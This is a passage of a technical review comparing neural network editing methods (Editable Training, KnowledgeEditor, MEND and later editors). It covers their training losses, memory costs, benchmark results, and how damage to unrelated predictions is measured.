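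Limiting how far the weights can change therefore gives some protection, though it is crude. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless cited these experiments as evidence that such limits can't prevent serious degradation after a single edit, and used a KL penalty in their own fine-tuning baseline instead. In the tests published with ROME in 2022, however, plain constrained fine-tuning scored higher than MEND.

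### MEND: a gradient is a product of two vectors

KnowledgeEditor uses the text of an edit to predict how to rescale the gradient. MEND instead takes the gradient itself as input and transforms it. Doing this directly would be impractical, because the gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. Even a network with no hidden layer would need two trillion weights to turn that gradient into a rank-one update, the simplest kind of matrix change.

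Mitchell and colleagues avoid this with a fact about how gradients arise. Suppose a layer receives the inputs $u$ and computes the outputs $Wu$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies input $u_j$ and adds the result to output $i$. By the chain rule its gradient is $\delta_i u_j$, so the whole gradient is the product of a column and a row. With $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$:

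$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the large matrix, the 20,000 numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ determine all 100 million entries of the gradient. MEND's network takes these two vectors as input and returns two new vectors of the same lengths, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is $W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. Each token in a text has its own $u$ and $\delta$, so MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the resulting changes.

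The formula also shows how an edit can be local. For another input that reaches the layer as $u'$, the output after the edit is

$$(W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top)\,u' = W u' - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u \cdot u')$$

The side effect depends on a dot product, as it did in the two-weight network. An ordinary gradient step uses $u$ itself, so it affects every input with similar features. MEND can learn to replace $u$ with a vector that matches paraphrases but not unrelated questions. Suppose that the first of two features is high for every question and the second is high only for questions about the UK's prime minister (the numbers are invented):

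| Question | Features | Dot product with $u = (2, 1)$ | Dot product with $\tilde u = (0, 5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| A paraphrase | (1.8, 1) | 4.6 | 5 |
| An unrelated question | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Editable Training can reduce the same dot products by changing the features the model computes, whereas MEND keeps those features and changes the direction of the step.

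At the start of training, MEND's network returns its input unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps. In tests on distilGPT-2, a small model that continues texts, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.27 when the network started from random weights instead. The network's inputs can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, and when the researchers left out the step that brings them to a common scale, edit success fell to 0.02.

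### The two training losses compared

MEND's loss has an edit term and a locality term:

$$L = c_e \cdot \big(-\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ are the edited weights, $x'_e$ is an input related to the edited one, $y'_e$ is the answer the model should now give for $x'_e$, and $x_{loc}$ is a random other input.

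| | Editable Training | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Locality term | KL divergence from original to edited model | the same |
| Edit term | remaining gap on the edited input | loss on a related input, such as a paraphrase |
| Ordinary task loss | yes | no |
| What training changes | the model's weights and the editor's step size | a separate network and a step size per layer |
| Second derivatives | yes | no |

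MEND keeps the locality term unchanged. For models that write text, it computes the divergence much as Sinitsin and colleagues did for translation, by comparing the original and edited models' predictions for each word of a reference answer. MEND changes the edit term to reward generalisation, which Editable Training had only tested. KnowledgeEditor had introduced the same change by training with paraphrases.

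The ordinary task loss is unnecessary because the model's weights stay fixed until someone makes an edit. This also removes the second derivatives. In the earlier example with one weight, $\theta = 1$, a gradient of −4 and a step size of 0.1, the trial step led to 1.4. Editable Training had to ask how that result changes when the *starting weight* changes, which depends on how the gradient itself changes. Now suppose MEND's network multiplied the gradient by a single number $\phi$, so that

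$$\theta' = \theta - 0.1 \cdot \phi \cdot (-4) = 1 + 0.4\,\phi$$

Training only has to know how $\theta'$ changes with $\phi$, and that is simply 0.4. The gradient is a fixed input to the calculation.

MEND replaces De Cao and colleagues' hard limit with a sum of weighted penalties, as in Editable Training, and sets the weight $c_e$ to 0.1 in every experiment. Mitchell and colleagues knew well the objection that a penalty doesn't forbid drift, but it had little effect on this next editor.

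### Which one edits better?

Mitchell and colleagues re-implemented Editable Training and compared it with MEND on three small models. They measured *edit success*, the average accuracy on edited inputs and related ones, and *drawdown*, the loss of accuracy on other inputs in percentage points. For distilGPT-2, drawdown is instead the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

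| | BERT-Base, fact-checking | BART-Base, questions | distilGPT-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: success | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning: drawdown | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 0.938 |
| KnowledgeEditor: success | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| KnowledgeEditor: drawdown | 0.4 | below 0.1 | 0.595 |
| Editable Training: success | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Editable Training: drawdown | 0.3 | below 0.1 | 0.094 |
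| MEND: success | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| MEND: drawdown | below 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

Editable Training was slightly better than MEND on questions and clearly better on text, where each edit specified ten tokens. MEND was slightly better on fact-checking. The fact-checking scores overstate how well all the editors worked, because the researchers drew the requested label at random from "true" and "false". About half of the requested labels must have matched the model's existing answer, so an editor that did nothing would have scored a success rate of about 0.5 with no drawdown.

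MEND performed better when the researchers applied several edits at once. They tested both methods on BART-Base, after training each for the number of edits used in the test.

| Simultaneous edits | Editable Training, success | MEND, success | Editable Training, drawdown | MEND, drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | below 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
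| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

(The paper's text gives MEND's success at 25 edits as 96%, which doesn't match the 0.89 in its table.)

These figures probably understate what Editable Training can do. To save computation, the re-implementation limited the editor to one gradient step, while Sinitsin and colleagues allowed up to ten and usually needed two to five. One step was enough for a single correction here, but it seems much less likely to be enough for 25 corrections that pull the weights in different directions. Allowing more steps would have made the comparison fairer.

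### Memory at scale

The main argument against Editable Training was that it needed more memory than the hardware had. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the extra copy of the original model, the second derivatives, and the fact that training changes all the weights. Because it changes all the weights, training has to store gradients and intermediate results for the entire model, even if the editor later changes only the last few layers.

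At full precision, each weight takes four bytes of memory, its second copy another four, and its gradient four more. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages per weight, which add eight. The total is roughly 20 bytes per weight, before counting any intermediate results.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights alone | Minimum for Editable Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 0.4 GB | 2.2 GB |
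| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 11 GB | 54 GB |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 11 GB | 56 GB |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 24 GB | 120 GB |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 44 GB | 220 GB |

The larger of the Stanford group's graphics cards, an Nvidia A40, has 48 GB of memory, which is consistent with their results. Editable Training worked on the models with around 100 million weights but, according to Mitchell and colleagues' conference slides, ran out of memory on T5-XL. MEND needs gradients only for the layers it edits and for its own small networks. Even for T5-XXL, it trained on a single card in less than a day, at half precision.

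The limit was partly due to the implementation. The researchers point out that known techniques, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, can reduce the memory needed, and that nobody had written an optimised version of Editable Training. They tried half precision for it too, but training became numerically unstable. Spreading the model over several cards would also have helped. But the method would still need the second copy, and needing several times the memory of its competitor becomes harder to justify as models grow.

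### Editing billions of weights

The researchers compared MEND, KnowledgeEditor and fine-tuning on the four large models. They also tried fine-tuning with the KL penalty, using one other random input per step.

| Edit success | GPT-Neo | GPT-J | T5-XL | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
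| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND had the highest success on every model. On GPT-J it also did the least damage, raising perplexity by 0.031 compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning. According to the paper's abstract, MEND is the only method that effectively edits models with more than ten billion weights. This overstates the results for T5-XXL, the only model of that size in the tests, where fine-tuning scored 0.87 for success against MEND's 0.89 and neither method lowered accuracy by as much as 0.1 points. MEND's clearest advantage on that model is speed, since it needs one step and fine-tuning may take up to a hundred.

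On GPT-Neo, the KL penalty alone cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but fewer edits succeeded. Limiting how much the outputs change therefore seems to help most when an editor has learned in advance which weight changes satisfy the limit.

KnowledgeEditor's collapse is harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that one number per row and column is too coarse for edits with long answers, and that translating text into weight changes is an indirect and difficult approach. Their training settings may also have contributed, since they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for KnowledgeEditor, one-thirtieth of the 0.0003 that De Cao and colleagues had used. KnowledgeEditor still got good results on BERT and BART at the lower rate, but the rate may have mattered more in models twenty to eighty times as large.

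The evidence on where to edit also differs between the two editors. KnowledgeEditor could change most of the model, but it mainly changed the attention matrices that determine which words the model attends to. MEND worked worse on the attention matrices than on the feed-forward layers of the same blocks, with success on GPT-J of 0.54 and 0.88 respectively. The best place to edit may depend on the editor and on the size of the model, so MEND's results don't show that KnowledgeEditor edited the wrong matrices.

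### Corrections that spread too far

The locality term that both learned editors inherited can fail to protect inputs close to the edited one. MEND protects random other inputs during training, and a random question is rarely that close. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra, it still answered that Ford makes the Mustang, but it now gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Another edited model named Mexico's new president when asked for the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues blame the easy locality examples and suggest training on harder ones.

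The new edit term may make this worse because it rewards corrections that spread to related questions, while little in the training limits how far they spread. Editable Training rewarded corrections only on the edited input, so it did less to encourage spreading.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested another version of the lookup table, one that responds to similar inputs. It stores the average features of an edited question and returns the new answer to any question whose features are close enough. On zsRE, this worked as well as MEND, with success above 0.99 and a drawdown of 0.2 points. On a harder version of the dataset, its success was 0.32, compared with 0.66 for MEND, and it failed almost completely on passages of ordinary text. It was also fragile, since doubling the permitted distance on zsRE raised the drawdown to 22 points. SERAC, which some of the same researchers built in 2022,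 replaced the fixed distance with a trained classifier.

### Were the objections fair?

The complaint about special training is weaker than it sounds. Sinitsin and colleagues had already prepared existing ImageNet classifiers in under 48 hours on one graphics card, in the same paper that their critics cited. KnowledgeEditor took about a day to train for fact-checking and three days for question answering, on four cards. Fine-tuning the models it would edit had taken ten minutes for fact-checking and three hours for question answering on the same four cards. The tasks and networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a learned editor clearly needs preparation too.

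Learned editors also need suitable data. In their slides, Mitchell and colleagues list as a requirement an "edit dataset" in which each entry contains an edit, an unrelated input, and a related input with its new answer. The edits needn't be true (one practice edit moves the birthplace of the writer Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa), but someone has to produce plausible answers and paraphrases for tens of thousands of them. Editable Training used ordinary training images with random labels, which was enough at least when the edits didn't have to generalise.

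Earlier methods were fairly criticized for being sensitive to their settings, and the newer methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. KnowledgeEditor learns where to change the model, so its users don't have to search over layers. But it has a limit $m$ that needs a schedule, and the researchers used values a hundred times smaller for question answering than for fact-checking. MEND used identical settings for all models, but its developers chose by hand which blocks to edit.

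The objection that has held up best is that preparing a model for editing changes it before anyone has asked for a correction. A company that has tested a model thoroughly would have to test the prepared version again. A separate editor leaves the model unchanged until the first edit.

### Who cited whom

The early lines of work were largely separate. Zhu and colleagues do not cite *Editable Neural Networks*, by Sinitsin and colleagues, although it had been public for more than a year. They describe their work as the first on modifying facts stored in Transformers, the type of network behind BERT. The claim is defensible in this narrow form because the Transformer that Sinitsin and colleagues had edited was a translation model, and they corrected its translations rather than facts.

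Both papers cite the work on elastic weight consolidation, so they share a starting point in research on forgetting. Both also define the problem as making a requested change while keeping everything else the same, but these similar definitions probably arose independently.

De Cao and colleagues brought the two lines together. They discuss both papers side by side and test constrained fine-tuning as a baseline. They also follow Sinitsin and colleagues in using RMSProp for ordinary fine-tuning. MEND cites all three earlier papers, and its opening paragraph cites Sinitsin and colleagues on issuing "patches" for deployed models.

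None of the three language-model papers cites *Model Patching*, by Goel and colleagues, which appeared in August 2020. A missing citation can't rule out influence, but the papers' content also suggests there was none. Neither KnowledgeEditor nor MEND groups inputs by a shared irrelevant feature or tries to equalise accuracy between subgroups. The word "patch" in this literature comes from the correction of single mistakes.

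### Learned editors since MEND

Researchers still train separate networks to edit other models. Recent examples are *EMSEdit* (2025) and Yang, Huang and colleagues' hypernetwork for vision transformers (2024), which learns which weights to change but not by how much.

Mitchell and colleagues had presented a choice between "intrinsic" editability, which training builds into the model, and "extrinsic" editability, which a separate editor provides. The 2026 retest of Editable Training suggests that the two can work together, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which served as extrinsic editors, did better on average when the classifiers had intrinsic editability.

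## How was damage to other predictions measured, and what was missed?

Which editor looks best depends partly on how researchers count the damage to other predictions, and the early papers counted different things.

| Measure | What it counts | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdown (Editable Training) | change in the error rate | the full test set: 10,000 CIFAR-10 or 50,000 ImageNet images |
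| Subgroup gap (CAMEL) | difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroup of a class | labelled test images from every subgroup |
| Accuracy on unchanged facts (constrained fine-tuning) | share of correct answers after the edit | one question on each of about 34,000 facts |
| Retain accuracy (KnowledgeEditor) | share of predictions that stay the same, right or wrong | other claims or questions from the validation data |
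| Drawdown (MEND) | loss of accuracy, or rise in perplexity | randomly sampled claims, questions or passages |

The subgroup gap compares a classifier's results on different subgroups, not its results before and after a patch, so a patch can close the gap by lowering accuracy on the strong subgroup. On Waterbirds, the gap for landbirds was 23.80 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.43 with CAMEL, partly because CAMEL did worse on landbirds photographed on land. Goel and colleagues also report robust accuracy, which doesn't improve if a patch only lowers accuracy on the strong subgroup.

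The gap in accuracy between groups reveals harm that an average hides. In a test with digits, an older method called invariant risk minimisation had an average accuracy of 84.85%, compared with 76.75% for ordinary training. But its accuracy gap between even digits with and without a zigzag line was 25.38 points, compared with 13.45 for ordinary training.

### No drawdown, 200 changed predictions

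Sinitsin and colleagues define locality by how many predictions change on a control set, but they report drawdown, the change in error. The two can be very different. Suppose a classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 test images, as their CIFAR-10 network does, and an edit breaks 100 correct answers and fixes 100 wrong ones. The classifier still makes 630 errors, so the drawdown is zero even though 200 predictions have changed.

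More generally, suppose an edit breaks $b$ correct predictions, repairs $r$ wrong ones and moves $s$ images from one wrong label to another. With $N$ test images,

$$\text{change in error} = \frac{b - r}{N}, \qquad \text{changed predictions} = \frac{b + r + s}{N}$$

If the predictions for another 50 images in the example changed from one wrong label to another, the share of changed predictions would rise from 2% to 2.5%, but the drawdown would still be zero. Many predictions can therefore change even when the drawdown is small, though a large drawdown does show that many changed.

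Sinitsin and colleagues also describe drawdown as a "mean absolute difference". Taken literally, this means an edit that removes 20 errors adds as much to the average as one that causes 20. Their training objective doesn't have these problems, because its KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions shift. They computed this divergence on every test image for 4,500 edits, but used it to plot and analyse patterns of side effects and did not report how many labels changed.

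Accuracy on unchanged facts has the same weakness. BERT-Base was already wrong on about 16,800 of those facts before Zhu and colleagues edited it, and an edit could have changed all of these answers to different wrong ones without affecting the accuracy.

The MEND paper by Mitchell and colleagues has the same mismatch, defining locality by the KL divergence on unrelated inputs but reporting drawdown. On the large T5 models, no editor lowered accuracy by as much as 0.1 points. The researchers suggest that these models may not have been fully trained on question answering, so an edit may have acted as a little extra training. If so, newly correct answers could have offset newly wrong ones, and the tiny drawdown is weak evidence of how many answers changed.

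### Should an editor preserve wrong answers?

De Cao and colleagues reported both kinds of measure, so their results show how much a net figure leaves out. Their fact-checking model has only two possible answers, so every changed prediction is either newly wrong or newly right. Its accuracy before editing was 77.1%. The last two columns follow from the two formulas, assuming both measures refer to the same claims.

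| Editor, fact-checking | Predictions changed | Relative loss of accuracy | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 13.05% | 2.25% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 5.93% | 0.10% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 1.45% | 0.24% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Constrained fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy but reversed about 6% of predictions. It lost slightly less accuracy than KnowledgeEditor but changed four times as many predictions, so which editor ranks higher depends on the measure.

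De Cao and colleagues argue that an editor should preserve all other predictions, including wrong ones, because the owner of a model in production may have analysed and tested them extensively. For example, a team that knows its classifier confuses two species can have a person check those cases. If an edit moves the errors to other species, the check no longer catches them, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

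An edit should also preserve the model's scores. Other software may rely on its probabilities, and if these shift, the owner may have to recalibrate the model so that answers given with 90% confidence are again right about 90% of the time. Retain accuracy doesn't reveal such shifts unless a label changes, so the researchers also plotted the scores before and after editing. Fine-tuning all layers changed many scores even where the label stayed the same. KnowledgeEditor preserved most scores, and it reversed labels mainly where the model had been uncertain.

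Retain accuracy doesn't require correct labels, so an owner can compute it on any inputs the system receives. The paper doesn't mention this practical advantage.

The main argument against retain accuracy is that it counts repairs as damage. If correcting the model's prediction for one bird also fixes the same mistake on another, retain accuracy falls, even though the model's owner would want that change. The measure is especially questionable for weak models. T5-small, one of the models that Mitchell and colleagues edited, answered only about 25% of the questions in a standard dataset correctly, so an editor with perfect retain accuracy would mostly preserve wrong answers.

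De Cao and colleagues' definition allows a prediction to change if the revised fact affects it, but in practice they treat every input other than the edited one as a control whose prediction should stay the same. If the edit names a new prime minister, the answer to a question about who leads the British government should change too, but that correct change would lower retain accuracy.

Preserving a system's wrong answers makes sense when people know about its errors and have planned for them, but much less sense when nobody has examined them. Separate figures for predictions that became wrong, became right or changed in some other way would be useful in both cases.

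### Counting only what breaks

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, took a position between these two. They worked at Amazon on a different problem, replacing an old classifier with a new one, and did not cite the work on Editable Training. Their example is photo software whose new version mislabels pictures that the old one got right. Users notice these mistakes even if the new version makes fewer mistakes overall.

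They call such a case a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is the share of test images that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,new} \ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,old} = y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and the two $\hat y_i$ are the predictions. In the earlier notation, the negative flip rate is $b/N$, which is 1% in the example with 630 errors.

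The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet twice, with the same data and method. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, a difference of 25 images out of 50,000. But the second network misclassified about 3,220 images that the first had classified correctly, or 6.44% of the test set, and it corrected almost as many of the first network's errors.

Editing was meant to replace retraining, so its side effects can be judged against those of retraining. With the best version of Editable Training, a realistic correction to a ResNet-18 changed the number of errors on 50,000 images by 73. Retraining changed the number of errors on the same images by only 25, but it broke about 3,220 correct predictions. Sinitsin and colleagues report only the net change for the edit, so the number of correct predictions it broke is unknown.

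Yan and colleagues then tried to reduce negative flips by training the second network partly to imitate the first. Their method, *focal distillation*, penalises differences between the two networks' outputs on every training image, but six times as strongly on images the first network classified correctly.

| How the second ResNet-18 learned | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
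| More weight on images the old network got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old network only where it was right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Imitating it equally on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |

Yan and colleagues say that a new model should copy the old one only when the old one is right, but training that way prevented fewer negative flips than copying it on every example. They explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples. So even someone who cares only about the correct answers may do better by also training the new model to imitate the wrong ones, with less weight. Too much emphasis on the correct answers also made the results worse, with negative flips rising to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55% at 21 times the weight.

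Preserving old answers also prevents some improvements. When a larger ResNet-50 replaced the ResNet-18, the error rate fell to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images were negative flips. One version of focal distillation cut these to 2.90%, with an error rate of 26.32%. Calculated as before, the share of images that the new network corrected fell from 9.3% to 6.8%.

Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked best. Two such ensembles, trained independently, had error rates of about 26% and a negative flip rate of only 1.70%. But every prediction requires running 16 networks, which the researchers consider impractical at scale.

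An editor starts from the old weights, but this alone does not prevent negative flips. In one test, the old network had trained on half of the images in each class and the new one on all of them. The negative flip rate was 3.98% when the new network started from scratch and 3.28% when it started from the old weights.

Researchers could apply the measure to editors unchanged if the control inputs have correct labels. In 2021, Xie and colleagues measured similar regressions in updates of language-processing models. Research on the measure has continued mainly for model updates, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

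### Damage close to the edit

A better count doesn't help if the control set contains few inputs that an edit is likely to harm. Averages over large test sets can hide severe local damage. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so an edit that made the classifier fail on an entire class would raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's drawdown of 1.77% corresponds to 177 images. If all 177 belonged to the edited image's original class, where most of the damage occurred, accuracy on that class would drop by 17.7 percentage points.

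Average accuracy can also hide damage to related facts. Zhu and colleagues' dataset has an average of about 830 facts per relation, and BERT-Base predicted roughly half of them correctly. If an edit to one birthplace made all the model's correct predictions about birthplaces wrong, accuracy on all unchanged facts would typically fall by only about 1.2 points. Their control set does include these vulnerable facts, whereas MEND's tests used random samples as control inputs, which may contain no close neighbours of the edited fact.

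CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME in 2022, includes questions about neighbouring facts. For an edit that changes a physicist's field to medicine, these questions cover the fields of other physicists. Editing GPT-2 XL with MEND roughly halved the share of these questions on which the model favoured the correct answer. In the MEND paper's tests, single edits lowered accuracy on random questions by at most 0.2 points. The models and datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to treat random questions as a substitute for neighbouring ones.

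Even CounterFact's test misses some damage. It compares the probabilities of only two answers, the old one and the new one. Suppose an edit changes one physicist's field from physics to medicine, and the model then calls another physicist a chemist. The second physicist's prediction still passes the test as long as "physics" remains more probable than "medicine". Questions about similar people also don't show whether the model still answers other questions about the edited person correctly.

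Inputs close in meaning to the corrected one are vulnerable, and so are inputs the model is unsure about. Most of the verdicts that KnowledgeEditor accidentally reversed were close to the boundary between "true" and "false", and Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to be images on which the classifier is relatively uncertain. These findings support the later practice of testing locality in vision transformers on images near the classifier's decision boundaries. But uncertainty alone didn't clearly separate the negative flips from other images, so a control set of only borderline cases would miss some of the damage.

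### Consequences of an edit

Some predictions ought to change along with the edited one. Mitchell and colleagues give the example that a model that has learned that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister should also deny that he is a private citizen. They acknowledge that their tests, which only reworded or shortened the edited input, don't cover such cases. Two later benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test the consequences of edits.

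Reversing the question is one of the simplest checks. If an edit teaches a model that the capital of Namibia is Windhoek, the model should also answer "Namibia" when asked which country has Windhoek as its capital. Guo and colleagues (2026) report that published editors for ordinary language models, which predict each word from the words before it, improve accuracy on such reversed questions by less than three percentage points. So the old concern that an edit changes an answer without changing what follows from it still applies to these editors.

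They attribute the problem to where such a model stores the association. At the subject's position in a sentence, the model has no access to later words. An editor that stores the new fact there links it to the subject and the preceding words, but creates no link from the new answer back to the subject.

Guo and colleagues worked on masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In these models, a question's wording influences the fact lookup from the first layer on, so differently worded questions about one fact reach it through different internal states. Their editor, Multi-View Edit, therefore makes several versions of one statement, hiding the answer in some, the answer and part of the wording in others, and the subject instead of the answer in others. It then searches for a change that works in the same direction for all versions. On the BAKE benchmark,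 this raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B.

In LLaDA-8B, Multi-View Edit did better on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects and on unrelated inputs than a version of the same editor that didn't vary the wording. In Dream-7B, locality was about the same for both. An editor can therefore sometimes apply a correction to more of the relevant questions without also applying it to more questions where it doesn't belong. At least for these two models, this revises the early picture of a fixed conflict between generalisation and locality.

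### One edit at a time

Most early tests applied each edit to a fresh copy of the original model and then averaged the damage. Such tests reveal little about a system that accumulates corrections, because shifts too small to change an answer individually can add up. As an invented example, suppose a network answers "yes" to an unrelated question whenever its score is positive. The score starts at 1, and each edit lowers it by 0.05. If a thousand edits were each made to a fresh copy, every copy would still answer "yes", and the test would show no damage. If the edits were made one after another to the same copy, the 20th would bring the score to zero and change the answer to "no". If the shifts went up or down at random, they would partly cancel out, and the total shift would typically take around 400 edits to reach 1.

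Figures for single edits can also overstate the damage to expect from many edits. One MEND edit to BART-Base lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. With an editor trained for 125 edits, Mitchell and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.2 points after that many, compared with the 25 points expected if the damage added up. However, a third of the corrections failed, which makes the low damage on other inputs less impressive.

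Later edits in a sequence may also undo earlier corrections. Sinitsin and colleagues plotted the overall error rate on test images over a sequence of edits, but that rate doesn't measure whether earlier corrections survive. Yang and colleagues (2025) checked this directly when they re-evaluated fine-tuning, and found that the earliest edits were the most likely to be lost.

The 2026 tests of CrispEdit confirm that a sequence of edits can do far more damage than tests of single edits suggest. Fine-tuning a model on one fact after another nearly destroyed its ability in mathematics, while training on the same facts together did much less harm. Much of the damage therefore came from training on the facts one at a time rather than from the number of facts.

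### Success on familiar wording

An editor that changes nothing causes no damage, so damage figures mean little without a reliable measure of success. Early tests of success used a narrow range of wordings. Zhu and colleagues asked one fixed question per fact. When Mitchell and colleagues edited models that continue text, the "related" input was the edited passage with up to half cut from the start. A model could pass by recognising the end of the passage.

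Measured success also depends on whether people or machines write the paraphrases. KnowledgeEditor, trained without paraphrases, gave the new answer to 86.50% of machine-made rewordings and 92.06% of human ones. De Cao and colleagues suspect that some machine-made versions were clumsy or had a different meaning, so artificial wording can understate success as well as overstate it.

QAEdit, a 2025 benchmark, uses realistic questions and free-form answers. Guo and colleagues tested Multi-View Edit on it, scoring each answer as exact, partly correct or wrong. On CounterFact and BAKE, at least 97.6% of edits succeeded on the edited statement itself. On QAEdit, only 32.5% of the answers that were wrong before editing became at least partly correct in LLaDA-8B, and 44.6% in Dream-7B. The benchmarks contain different facts, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But Multi-View Edit was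 designed to handle varied wording, so the drop is strong evidence that success on the edited statement overstates the success users would see.

The format of a prompt can affect an edited model's answers almost as much as the wording. In the CrispEdit comparison, models edited with the improved fine-tuning procedure gave the right answer far less often when the prompt lacked a question-and-answer context.
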